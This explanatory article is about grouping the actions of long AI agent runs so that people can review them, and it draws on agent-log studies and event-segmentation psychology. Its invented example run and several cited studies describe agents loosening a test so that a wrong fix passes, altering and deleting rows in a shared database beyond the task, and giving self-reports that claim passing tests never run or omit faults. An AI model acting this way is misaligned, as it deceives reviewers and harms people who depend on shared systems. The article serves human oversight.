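# Grouping the actions of a long AI agent run by subgoal, time or resource so that people can review it

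## What an agent run leaves behind and three ways to group it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by operating other software. It can edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages, and it picks each step after receiving the result of the one before. People now give agents tasks that take hours and return when the work is over. A reviewer then has to decide whether to accept the results and whether anything needs undoing. A long run can contain hundreds of steps, so many review displays fold them into groups that open on a click. The designer of such a display can group steps that served the same purpose, happened in the same stretch of time, or touched the same file or outside system. Each choice puts different steps side by side, and may therefore make different mistakes easy to notice.

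### Runs, actions and the records of them

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses a practical one, which is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. A tool is any software the model can call. Another program sits between the model and its tools. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness, and other writers call it the scaffold.

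*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent works through a task. The user's request goes to the model, which either answers or issues one or more tool calls. The software runs those calls and adds the results to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. An action is one tool call together with its result. A run is everything the agent does between receiving a task and stopping. *TraceLab* uses "request" for roughly the same unit as a run, and "session" for a longer exchange in which a user may set many tasks in a row.

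A run usually leaves three records, which *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares. The stated plan is what the agent announces it will do, either in prose ("I'll read the config, then run the tests") or as entries in a task list. The self-report is the agent's closing message about what it did. The agent writes both of these, but the harness writes the third record, the log, adding an entry as each tool call happens. A reviewer can therefore check the plan and the self-report against the log. There is a lot to check, because a self-report refers on average to about one action in eleven.

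Zhu and colleagues found that the logs of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, contain the user's messages, the agent's running commentary, every tool call with its exact arguments and every result as raw text, all timestamped. Both products store the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so a reviewer can see what the agent did more easily than why it did it.

### Why people do not read the whole log

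Most runs are short enough to read. Zhu and colleagues collected the logs of 43 developers and found that half of all requests led to two tool calls or fewer. The mean was 10.8 because a minority of requests led to many more. About one in ten led to 30 calls or more, and one in a hundred led to at least 113. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, gives a similar average of around 10 actions per instruction, though some instructions led to more than 100. Whole sessions are longer. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had 25 tool calls, and the 99th percentile was 1,438. Grouping helps people review the minority of runs that are long.

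The number of actions also understates how much there is to read, because the log includes whatever the tools returned. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured the logs of 3,973 runs in which coding agents tried to repair real faults from open-source projects. The average log had 35,664 lines and 3,047,249 characters. At six characters per word, that is about half a million words, which would take more than thirty hours to read at 250 words a minute.

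Log length varied widely around the average. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, logs averaged 2,004 lines under the OpenHands harness and 144,587 under SWE-agent, although the OpenHands runs contained more distinct actions (about 60 against 46). Much of the length therefore comes from how the harness writes its log, and a line count is a poor guide to how much an agent did. Six of the eight combinations of harness and model averaged under 16,000 lines. The models date from 2025, and each task was a single repair. Even a log of 2,004 lines would fill about forty printed pages.

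Zhao and colleagues point out that time spent studying a log partly cancels the time saved by delegating the work. The actions a reviewer is looking for may also be rare. Of the 355,942 actions in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from under half an hour to over 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty working out what the agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set a sample size to 20 when it should have been 2,000. Suh and colleagues argue that a log's order, and not just its length, makes it hard to review, because a reader's question may not follow the order of events. To compare two findings, for example, the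 reader has to go back and forth between distant entries and remember the details. Asking the agent for a summary helps less than one might hope. Questions work when the reviewer already knows what to ask about, but after a long run the reviewer often doesn't yet know what deserves attention.

### An invented run of 24 actions

The following run is invented. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing date test in a software project and to open a pull request, which is a proposal that colleagues merge a change into the shared code. The agent takes 24 actions:

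1. Read the issue (the written description of the problem)
2. Read parser.py
3. Read test_dates.py
4. Run the tests: one fails
5. Edit parser.py
6. Run the tests: a package is missing
7. Edit requirements.txt
8. Install packages
9. Run the tests: database error
10. Read staging.env
11. Edit staging.env to use the shared staging database
12. Run a migration on that database
13. Run the tests: two fail
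14. Loosen an assertion in test_dates.py
15. Run the tests: they pass
16. Read parser.py
17. Edit parser.py
18. Run the tests: they pass
19. Delete rows from the staging database
20. Restore staging.env
21. Commit the change
22. Push it
23. Open the pull request
24. Post to the team channel

The code in parser.py interprets dates, and test_dates.py contains its tests. The file requirements.txt lists the outside packages the project needs. The whole team uses the staging database, which belongs to a test copy of the live system, and staging.env holds the settings for connecting to that database. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure. Committing saves a change in the project's history, and pushing uploads it to the copy that colleagues share.

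The run has two faults. The first is at action 14, where the agent loosened a test's assertion (the line that states the expected result) until the test accepted a wrong date. The fix in parser.py was wrong, the later edit at action 17 did not correct it, and the passing tests at actions 15 and 18 now hide the error. The second fault is a pair of side effects, which are changes to a resource that the task did not ask for. The agent altered the structure of a database that other people rely on at action 12 and deleted rows from it at action 19. Some other changes are harmless because the agent reversed its edit to staging.env at action 20, the tests needed the missing package, and this team expects a post about every pull request. In its self-report, the agent could truthfully state that all tests pass and that the pull request is open without mentioning either fault.

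Side effects of this sort turn up in tests. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents thousands of routine jobs and counted actions that went beyond the job. Agents modified unrelated files, and in as many as 53% of cases they made unnecessary changes to the computing environment. On tasks that asked only for a piece of code, however, no combination of agent and model exceeded 10%. A language model judged the environment changes by reading the logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found overreach in ordinary use too, with agents exceeding the developer's request in 10.20% of the misalignment it identified.

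### Groups and levels

A group is a set of actions that a display shows under one label and that the reviewer can open. Inside may be single actions or smaller groups, and each layer of detail is a level. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, designed a prototype with a two-level timeline, in which a step labelled "install dependencies" opens to show the operations it contains. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, use three levels for systems in which several agents work together. The top level gives the overall plan and its progress, the middle one the goal-directed pieces of work, and the bottom one the log entries for concrete operations. (They reserve the word "action" for the middle level, so one of their actions may contain many tool calls.)

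Groupings differ in whether an action can appear more than once. In a partition, each of the 24 actions belongs to exactly one group, so the group sizes add up to 24. If every action has a group and some have two or more, the groups overlap and their sizes add up to more than 24. A partition suits a reviewer who wants to check the whole run, because opening every group shows each action exactly once. The disadvantage is that an action with more than one role can still go in only one group. Action 13, for example, runs the code in parser.py, applies the tests in test_dates.py and uses the staging database. A partition by file or system has to put it under one of the three, and a reviewer who opens either of the other two groups will not find it there.

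Groups also differ in whether their actions are consecutive. Actions 6, 7 and 8, in which the agent finds that a package is missing and installs it, form an unbroken group. The actions that read or edit parser.py directly are 2, 5, 16 and 17, which form a scattered group with ten other actions between 5 and 16.

The eight developers whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed described the need for scattered groups. One piece of agent behaviour can be near the beginning of a log and a closely related one in the middle, and the developers had to connect them by hand. A scattered group connects them for the reviewer, but it leaves out whatever happened in between, which may explain the later action.

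The two distinctions are independent, since the groups in a partition may be unbroken, scattered or a mixture. Twenty-four actions have 23 gaps between them, and a designer who wants unbroken groups can cut or not cut at each gap, which gives 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible partitions. Allowing scattered groups raises the number to about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. A display therefore needs a rule for deciding which actions belong together, and that rule is the basis of the grouping.

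### Subgoal, time and resource

A subgoal is an intermediate result that a set of actions was meant to produce. In the invented run, "give the tests a database to run against" might include actions 10, 11 and 12, along with the clean-up at 19 and 20. Grouping by subgoal shows the reviewer what each action was for, and subgoals can contain smaller subgoals. A group's actions may be scattered through the run, and groups overlap if one action serves two subgoals. Subgoals are hard to identify because a log records each call but does not reliably record its purpose. A person or a program has to infer the purpose from the plan, the commentary and the actions, and two competent people may infer different subgoals.

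Grouping by time cuts the run into phases, each an unbroken stretch of actions. Cuts after actions 4 and 20 would divide the example into investigating the problem, working on the fix and delivering it. The phases always form a partition, and each action stays next to the ones that led up to it. The log already gives the order, so a designer only has to choose where to cut, and might use pauses, changes in the type of work or a fixed number of actions. Jyu and colleagues, for instance, colour the actions of a coding run according to whether the agent was locating a fault, patching it or validating the patch.

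A resource is anything that an action reads or changes. For an agent that operates a computer, Peng and Li's resources include files, folders, passwords, installed packages, network ports and message recipients. Their prototype shows the same run both as a timeline and as a map of everything the agent touched. They drew the idea from interviews in which people worried less about whether the agent had finished the task than about what it had left changed. "Afterward I may have no idea what else it changed," one participant told them. The actions in a resource group are usually scattered through the run, and groups overlap when one action touches several resources. Much of the evidence for assigning actions to groups comes from file names and commands in the log, though a command such as "run the tests" can touch resources that it does not name. In the example, a group for the staging database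 would contain the migration at action 12, the test runs at 13, 15 and 18, and the deletion at action 19.

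## What reviewers need to find and how they look for it

A grouping helps when it puts the actions that answer a reviewer's question in one place. The designer's first job is therefore to list the questions, before choosing between subgoal, time and resource. For the invented run, the list might look like this:

- Does parser.py now interpret dates correctly?
- Did the agent change any tests, and why?
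- Did it do everything the developer asked for?
- What did it decide without asking?
- What did it change outside the project, and did it put those things back?

A reviewer can answer the question about tests by looking at action 14, but the question about changes outside the project involves actions that are far apart in the log, including the database work at actions 12 and 19.

Some methods for evaluating agents define what to look for before examining the log. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a procedure in which experts settle the claim under evaluation, the criteria for success and the milestones before software scans the logs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) turns each of 21 categories of error into a statement that the run contains no error of that kind. A failed statement counts as a finding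 only if the system can attach verified evidence from a particular place in the log.

Studies of past failures can suggest questions to add. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* sorts 16,118 episodes, in each of which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work, into seven forms:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
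| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several forms. A language model assigned the labels, and it matched the experts' labels for 84% of a checked sample. The bigger limitation is that the episodes include only faults that a developer noticed and mentioned in the conversation, whereas a review exists largely to find faults that nobody has noticed.

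### Five kinds of fault

The seven forms describe what went wrong, but a designer choosing a grouping also needs to know where in the log to find the evidence. The location differs among five kinds of fault: a mistake in one action, a mistake that spreads to later actions, a required step that was never done, an unstated assumption and a side effect. One piece of bad work can involve several of these.

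When an agent makes a mistake within one action, such as passing a wrong argument or picking an unsuitable tool, a reviewer who opens that action can see all the evidence, because it contains both the call and its result. If the agent had mistyped the file name at action 2, the error message would have appeared in the same action. Agents often notice such mistakes themselves, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that they corrected 20.21% of malformed commands without prompting. Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to spot from the final result. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a language model that looked for faults using only the outcome of a run detected 34% of the cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, while one that read each step detected all of them.

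A mistake spreads when later actions rely on it. The edit at action 14 loosened an assertion, and the later test results, the commit and the pull request all depend on it. The reviewer needs action 14 to repair the fault and the later actions to know what else to redo, but unrelated database work at actions 19 and 20 falls between them. Misdiagnoses often spread in this way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes agents that mistook a build failure in particular files for a caching problem and carried on as if they had confirmed it. In 41.01% of the misdiagnoses, the agent had acted before gathering enough information.

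When an agent never does something it was required to do, there is no action for a reviewer to open. Suppose the developer had also asked for an entry in the project's list of changes. None of the 24 actions writes one, but to be sure of that, a reviewer has to check the list of requirements against the whole log and rule out every action that might have written it. A confident self-report makes this kind of fault especially easy to miss. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass", but none of the twelve actions in the log ran a test. The only commands were text searches through the test files.

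An unstated assumption is a choice that the agent makes where the task leaves a gap, without telling the user. In the example, the developer never said which database the tests should use, and the agent chose the shared one in an edit at action 11 that looks harmless on its own. To recognise the assumption, a reviewer has to compare the task description with that edit and the later actions that depend on it, so the evidence is scattered and part of it lies outside the log. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, underspecified requests account for 44.10% of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer's wishes. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

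A reviewer can usually find the action that caused a side effect, but it is harder to tell which changes remained at the end of the run. For instance, the agent restored staging.env but never reversed the migration. To check this, the reviewer needs to see every action that touched the same resource, and those actions are often scattered through the run.

Side effects outside the code deserve disproportionate attention because they are more likely to be hard to reverse. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found 1,372 episodes with damage to a system. About three quarters affected the code or the state of the task, and only 3.57% reached external systems. But of the 11 episodes where the damage was hard to reverse, five involved external systems and four involved the wider project, such as its version history.

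A search for dangerous commands can find some of these cases quickly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's patterns matched 0.3% of actions and covered forced pushes (which overwrite shared history), hard resets (which discard uncommitted work) and deletions of whole folders. Such a search can miss serious changes. Similar patterns would match neither the migration nor the deleted rows in the invented run.

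### Automatic searches for faults

If software could find every fault, reviewers would need groupings much less. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an early test of whether it can, collected the logs of 148 agent runs and had people with debugging experience mark the errors. They found 841 errors and spent 30 to 40 minutes on each log. *TRAIL* classes each error as one of reasoning, of planning and coordination, or of system execution. Badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions made up nearly 42% of the errors. Failures of outside services were rare but could be catastrophic.

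Deshpande and colleagues then asked eight language models to categorize and locate each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of errors in runs where the agent searched for information (the GAIA part of the collection) and 5% in runs where it repaired software (the SWE-bench part). Some logs exceeded the models' input limits. The models tested date from spring 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

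Better methods soon raised the scores, at least for location. *AgentCompass* (2025) raised location accuracy from 0.546 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.657 on the information searches, but only from 0.238 to 0.250 on the software repairs. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) replaced a single general judge with several specialised ones, each given a separate question, such as whether the agent had kept to its plan or had called its tools correctly. On a test portion of the information searches, the specialised judges located 241 of 281 errors (86%). A single judge located 31%, or 49% when it also received a description of how the agent was built. This result supports listing the questions first, but the judges were language models and the result may not carry over to people.

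Scores from different papers are hard to compare because "location accuracy" has two meanings. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), it is the share of reported errors whose location matches a marked one. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, it is the share of marked errors that the system found. If a run has ten marked errors and a system reports only three, all correctly, it scores 100% on the first definition and 30% on the second. Reviewers care about both figures because false alarms waste their time and missed errors go unreviewed. Two of the specialised judges in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* each did well on only one of these measures. The plan-adherence judge found 86% of the relevant errors but raised many false alarms. The tool-calling judge missed many errors, but 88% of its reports were correct.

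### What a self-report leaves out

Many reviewers begin with the agent's self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the log such reports cover, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. They call the uncovered share omission:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim in the report matches ÷ all actions in the log)

To calculate omission, they had a language model split each self-report into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to the first action that contained the name. For claims still unmatched, a language model searched the log for a matching action. In the invented run, a report that "all tests pass and the pull request is open" makes two claims, which match two of 24 actions, so omission is about 0.92.

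Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, which gives the figure of one action in eleven. Much of this omission occurs because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since a claim can match only one action, four claims about 59 actions cannot bring omission below 0.93. The measure also understates how much some fair summaries cover. "Installed the missing package" describes actions 6 to 8 well enough, but it counts as covering only one of them.

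Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log, but this measure failed validation. They judged 99 claims by hand and agreed with the language model on 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. The model accepted too many claims as supported, 67% compared with 36% in the human coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The same model supplied many of the matches behind the omission figure, where accepting too many matches would make omission look too low.

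In another check, which did not depend on matching, a language model received only the self-report and tried to reconstruct how many actions of each type, such as reading, writing or running commands, the agent had taken. It scored 0.202 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A thin report was also a weak warning sign, since omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

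### How people review a run

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The participants worked at a large technology firm and knew about agents, but had not used this interface. Magentic-UI already groups actions under the steps of the agent's plan, and a user can collapse each group into a summary.

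The participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart, and another was to save all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site to a file. The third was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. One of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

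Most of the problems in the aquarium task came from unstated assumptions. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because the interface flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The pizza order failed for a different reason. The text record listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A display that groups such descriptions without linking them to the underlying results would leave reviewers open to the same mistake.

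Four participants concentrated on the final result and paid little attention to the steps. Another four looked further only if something in the output seemed unlikely or wrong. That habit works when a fault is visible in the result, but an estimated ticket price looks like any other price. One participant did notice that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The numbers are small, and this study tested only one display, so it cannot show whether another grouping would have prevented the errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared alternative displays in two later studies.

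Extra checking does not help much if reviewers check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and participants misread that evidence in five of them.

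In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not expose this defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. When people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

In the second half of the experiment, after participants had seen their earlier results, the share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They recognised defects more often when they checked, although they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Each task involved a single function, so the experiment is better evidence of how people look for errors than of how they handle a long log. The results still suggest that a display should help reviewers decide what to test, as well as make the actions easy to open.

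Interviews about ordinary work show a similar pattern. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly checked its work afterwards. Many took shortcuts to save time. They treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. Some were much more thorough, and one read and approved every line.

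Each shortcut misses certain faults. A reviewer who relied on the tests would accept the invented run, because the agent had changed the test. The plan is also a weak substitute for the log. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare the two, agents left out 27.7% of their planned steps on average. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its self-report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. A reviewer may therefore find that the report matches the plan even though the agent did something else.

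Some developers went through the changes file by file, using a display called a diff that shows what was added and removed. This is a simple way of grouping by resource. In the invented run, it would show the reviewer the altered test but not the database, which is not one of the project's files. Reviewing this way also becomes tiring when the agent revises its work, because developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, so people reviewing longer runs may behave differently.

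The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they oversaw the agent according to the task's risk and complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several skipped the reasoning the agent displayed because there was too much of it. A display that requires patient reading will therefore fail some users, particularly when they are in a hurry.

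*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy had a clearer effect on how often participants encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected them. Participants encountered fewer of these actions under strategies built around a plan, but their ability to step in did not improve as strongly. Stepping in depended partly on recognising that a moment called for judgment. The participants were supervising runs in progress, when stopping the agent could still prevent harm, but a reviewer working afterwards has to recognise the same moments in the log. For displays of runs in progress, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of failed delegation, proposes organising actions by goals and subgoals instead of chronologically.

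## How people divide an activity they are watching into events

Grouping an agent's actions for display means choosing where each group ends, and reviewers may find some divisions easier to follow than others. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied where people make such divisions themselves, mostly by showing them films of everyday activity. They call each dividing point an event boundary, the moment when an observer judges that one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun.

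This research is most relevant to grouping by time, because people who mark boundaries in a film divide it into continuous stretches. The changes that lead them to mark a boundary include changes of goal and of object, which resemble the bases for grouping by subgoal and by resource.

### Marking boundaries with a button

The psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard method for studying how people divide activity into events in 1973. *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition* (Tınaz and Ünal, 2026) describes participants watching a film of an actor carrying out several activities and pressing a button at each new unit. Later researchers usually ask people to press the button when one meaningful unit ends and another begins, and let them decide what is meaningful.

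Experimenters can also influence the size of the events people mark. In *Aging and the segmentation of narrative film* (Kurby, Asiala and Mills, 2013), 80 people watched *The Red Balloon*, a children's film of about 33 minutes, twice. They marked the largest units they found meaningful on one viewing (coarse segmentation) and the smallest on the other (fine segmentation). They had practised on a four-minute film of a man building a toy boat, with a target of three coarse units or six fine ones. The number of boundaries in such an experiment therefore depends on the training as well as the film.

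Even with the same instructions, people differ widely in how many boundaries they mark. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, reanalysed the button presses that 205 people used to mark boundaries in a seven-and-a-half-minute story. On the first hearing, they marked 26 boundaries on average, but individual totals ranged from 3 to 86. The presses still clustered, and averaging them over time gave 19 peaks, which the researchers took as the group's consensus. According to Lugtmeijer, Oetringer and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal dedifferentiation of neural states with age during naturalistic viewing*, boundaries are also reliable when the same person repeats the task.

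Observers agree on some boundaries far more than others. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, Lee and Chen (2024) classed the boundaries in ten short films as weak, moderate or strong by how many of 15 or 16 observers had marked each. Four other people then rated the boundaries directly, and their ratings supported using agreement as a measure of strength.

The method requires viewers to follow the story and look for boundaries at the same time, which Lugtmeijer and colleagues call a double task. Viewers also need a good deal of explanation about what a "fine" or "coarse" unit might be, as Tınaz and Ünal point out. An alternative avoids both problems by turning the film into a series of still images, which participants click through at their own pace. They look longer at the images that others have judged to be boundaries, although nobody has asked them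 to find any.

### Scoring how well one person agrees with the rest

Pitts, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*, showed people films of activities such as washing dishes and making breakfast. They measured how closely each viewer's boundaries matched the group's with a segmentation agreement score, which takes four steps:

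1. Divide the film into one-second bins.
2. For each bin, work out the share of the group who pressed the button.
3. Write one viewer's presses as a row of ones and zeros, and correlate that row with the group's shares.
4. Rescale the correlation to between 0 and 1, to allow for how many boundaries the viewer marked.

Suppose that ten people have watched eight seconds of film and an eleventh viewer needs a score:

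| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten who pressed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Eleventh viewer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.55. With two presses, the viewer could have reached 0.96 at most, by choosing seconds 3 and 6, and −0.45 at worst, by choosing two seconds that nobody else chose. A simple way to rescale is to ask how far the viewer got between those limits:

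score = (correlation − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible) = (0.55 + 0.45) ÷ (0.96 + 0.45) ≈ 0.71

Rescaling matters most for people who press very rarely or very often. A viewer who pressed only in second 3 would have a correlation of 0.76, the highest possible with a single press, so the score is 1. Without rescaling, pressing only once would make this viewer seem to agree less with the group than someone who pressed in seconds 3 and 6.

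With bins, a small difference in timing can count as a disagreement. Presses at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds fall into different bins, although the two viewers probably noticed the same thing. Lee and Chen allowed for this by counting every press as covering the second before and the second after it. The problem doesn't arise with written material, because readers mark a place in the text. In an agent's log, the gaps between actions could serve as the bins, and the invented run would have 23 of them.

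A high score means that a viewer's divisions are typical, not that they are correct. The score also works only for groups of consecutive actions, so groupings by subgoal or resource that scatter a group's actions across the run need other measures.

### Small units inside large ones

A display with several levels works only if its smaller groups fit inside its larger ones. Suppose a reviewer makes coarse cuts in the invented run after actions 4 and 20, and fine cuts after 4, 5, 8, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 22. Both coarse cuts are also fine cuts, so each large group divides into complete smaller ones. If the fine cuts had come after 19 and 21 instead of 20, one small group would have contained both restoring staging.env (action 20) and committing the fix (action 21), which belong to different large groups.

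Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001), in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, tested whether the small units people see in an activity nest inside the large ones. Participants watched films of routine activities and marked coarse units on one viewing and fine units on another. Some also described each unit as they marked it. Both the boundaries and the descriptions formed a hierarchy of parts within wholes, like washing one plate within washing the dishes. The hierarchy was clearer when people described the units while marking them, and slightly clearer when the activity was familiar. If the same holds for agent logs, asking whoever builds a grouping to label each group may help the groups nest.

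Later results fit this pattern. Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *IBES*, filmed someone replacing a laptop's memory and someone assembling a pump, and every cluster of coarse boundaries that viewers marked in the two films had a counterpart among the fine ones. In *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema*, viewers of six feature films marked more boundaries at scene breaks, where the place or time changes, than within scenes, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. However, Kurby and colleagues cite earlier work in which older adults' fine boundaries lined up less well with their coarse ones than younger adults' did.

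### Why people perceive a boundary

The best-known explanation is event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007. The theory is that people keep a simplified picture of the current situation in mind, called an event model, and use it to predict what will happen next. They keep the same model until its predictions start to fail, then update it and experience the update as an event boundary.

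Zacks (2025), in *Event Cognition*, gives the example of watching someone make banana bread. While the cook is mashing bananas, a viewer can predict the next movement quite well. When the mashing ends, the next movement is harder to predict, so prediction errors rise and the viewer perceives the start of a new event.

One objection is that people also perceive boundaries at changes they can see coming. Geerligs, Gözükara and colleagues (2022), in *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation*, take this as a sign that other mechanisms are involved. At the end of the invented run, for example, readers can expect the agent to commit its change, push it and open a pull request once the tests have passed and it has cleaned up. Most would probably still say that a new part of the job begins at action 21.

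Researchers have proposed several rival explanations for such cases. Geerligs and colleagues mention a proposal that people have learned categories of event and perceive a boundary when they recognise that a new category applies. Zacks lists other accounts, in which viewers perceive a boundary when the scene itself changes, when they infer that a new cause is driving the activity, or when they know from experience that a familiar sequence is about to end. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, argue that the stability of the surrounding context matters more than prediction error in dividing up memories. Zacks describes the question as a current controversy and thinks that several mechanisms may work together.

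The dispute affects what the designer of a review display would measure. A program that followed event segmentation theory would have to estimate how surprising each action was, while one that looked for changes in the situation could use facts such as which file an action touched. *Situational Dimensions drive Event Boundaries* (2025) provides some support for the second, simpler approach. The researchers used the boundaries in one story to develop rules for rating changes of place, goal and the like. A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, then used those changes to predict boundaries in a second story better than chance. The researchers describe the result as preliminary.

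### Which changes people mark

Researchers already had a list of changes to look for from studies of reading. According to the event-indexing model, which Rolf Zwaan and colleagues developed in the 1990s, readers keep track of the time, the place, the characters, their goals and the causes of what happens. When any one of them changes, readers have to update their picture of the story, and they tend to slow down. In later experiments, researchers added the objects that characters handle to the list.

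No one in these experiments looked at agent logs, but each kind of change has a plausible counterpart in the invented run:

| What changes | In a film or story | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A character begins an action with a new aim | The agent turns from cleaning up to delivering the fix, after action 20 |
| Object | A character handles something else | The agent moves from parser.py to test_dates.py, after action 2 |
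| Place | A character moves somewhere else | The agent goes from the project's files to the shared database, after action 11 |
| Character | The focus shifts to someone new | The agent addresses its colleagues, after action 23 |
| Cause | Something new sets off the activity | A missing package prompts an edit, after action 6 |
| Time | The story jumps ahead | A long pause separates two timestamps |

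Speer, Zacks and Reynolds (2004), in *Perceiving Narrated Events*, tested which of these changes coincide with boundaries. They used stories from *One Boy's Day*, a detailed record of a seven-year-old boy's day in the 1940s, including scenes of him waking up, playing in the schoolyard and attending a music class. In one experiment, 32 people listened to the stories; in another, 32 people read them on paper and drew lines between words. Both groups marked coarse and fine units. The researchers coded every clause for the six kinds of change and used these codes to predict where each participant would mark boundaries.

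Boundaries between large events went with changes of character, place, goal and cause. Boundaries between small events were more closely related to changes in the objects the characters were handling. The researchers also coded references to time but did not list them with either kind of boundary. The results were consistent whether people listened or read. Speer and colleagues concluded that small events depend on physical interactions and large ones on goals and plans. If that carried over to agent runs, it would suggest grouping actions by subgoal at the top level of a display and by resource below that.

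In a later study, *Segmentation in Reading and Film Comprehension*, Zacks, Speer and Reynolds (2009) tested written stories and a film, *The Red Balloon*, which they coded frame by frame. They again found that boundaries were related to changes of character, place, object and goal. According to Kurby and colleagues' summary, viewers were more likely to mark a boundary at changes of character, goal, cause, place and object whether they were looking for large or small units. Object changes therefore matter for large units too, at least in a film whose story centres on one object, the balloon. The pattern in the stories about Raymond is better read as a difference of emphasis than as a rule.

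The cues people use also depend on the activity. In films of everyday tasks, according to *The role of character goals and changes in body position*, viewers rely heavily on visible body movements, probably because these indicate progress towards a goal. An agent's log contains no such movements, and in that respect it is closer to a written story, where readers have to rely on changes in the situation.

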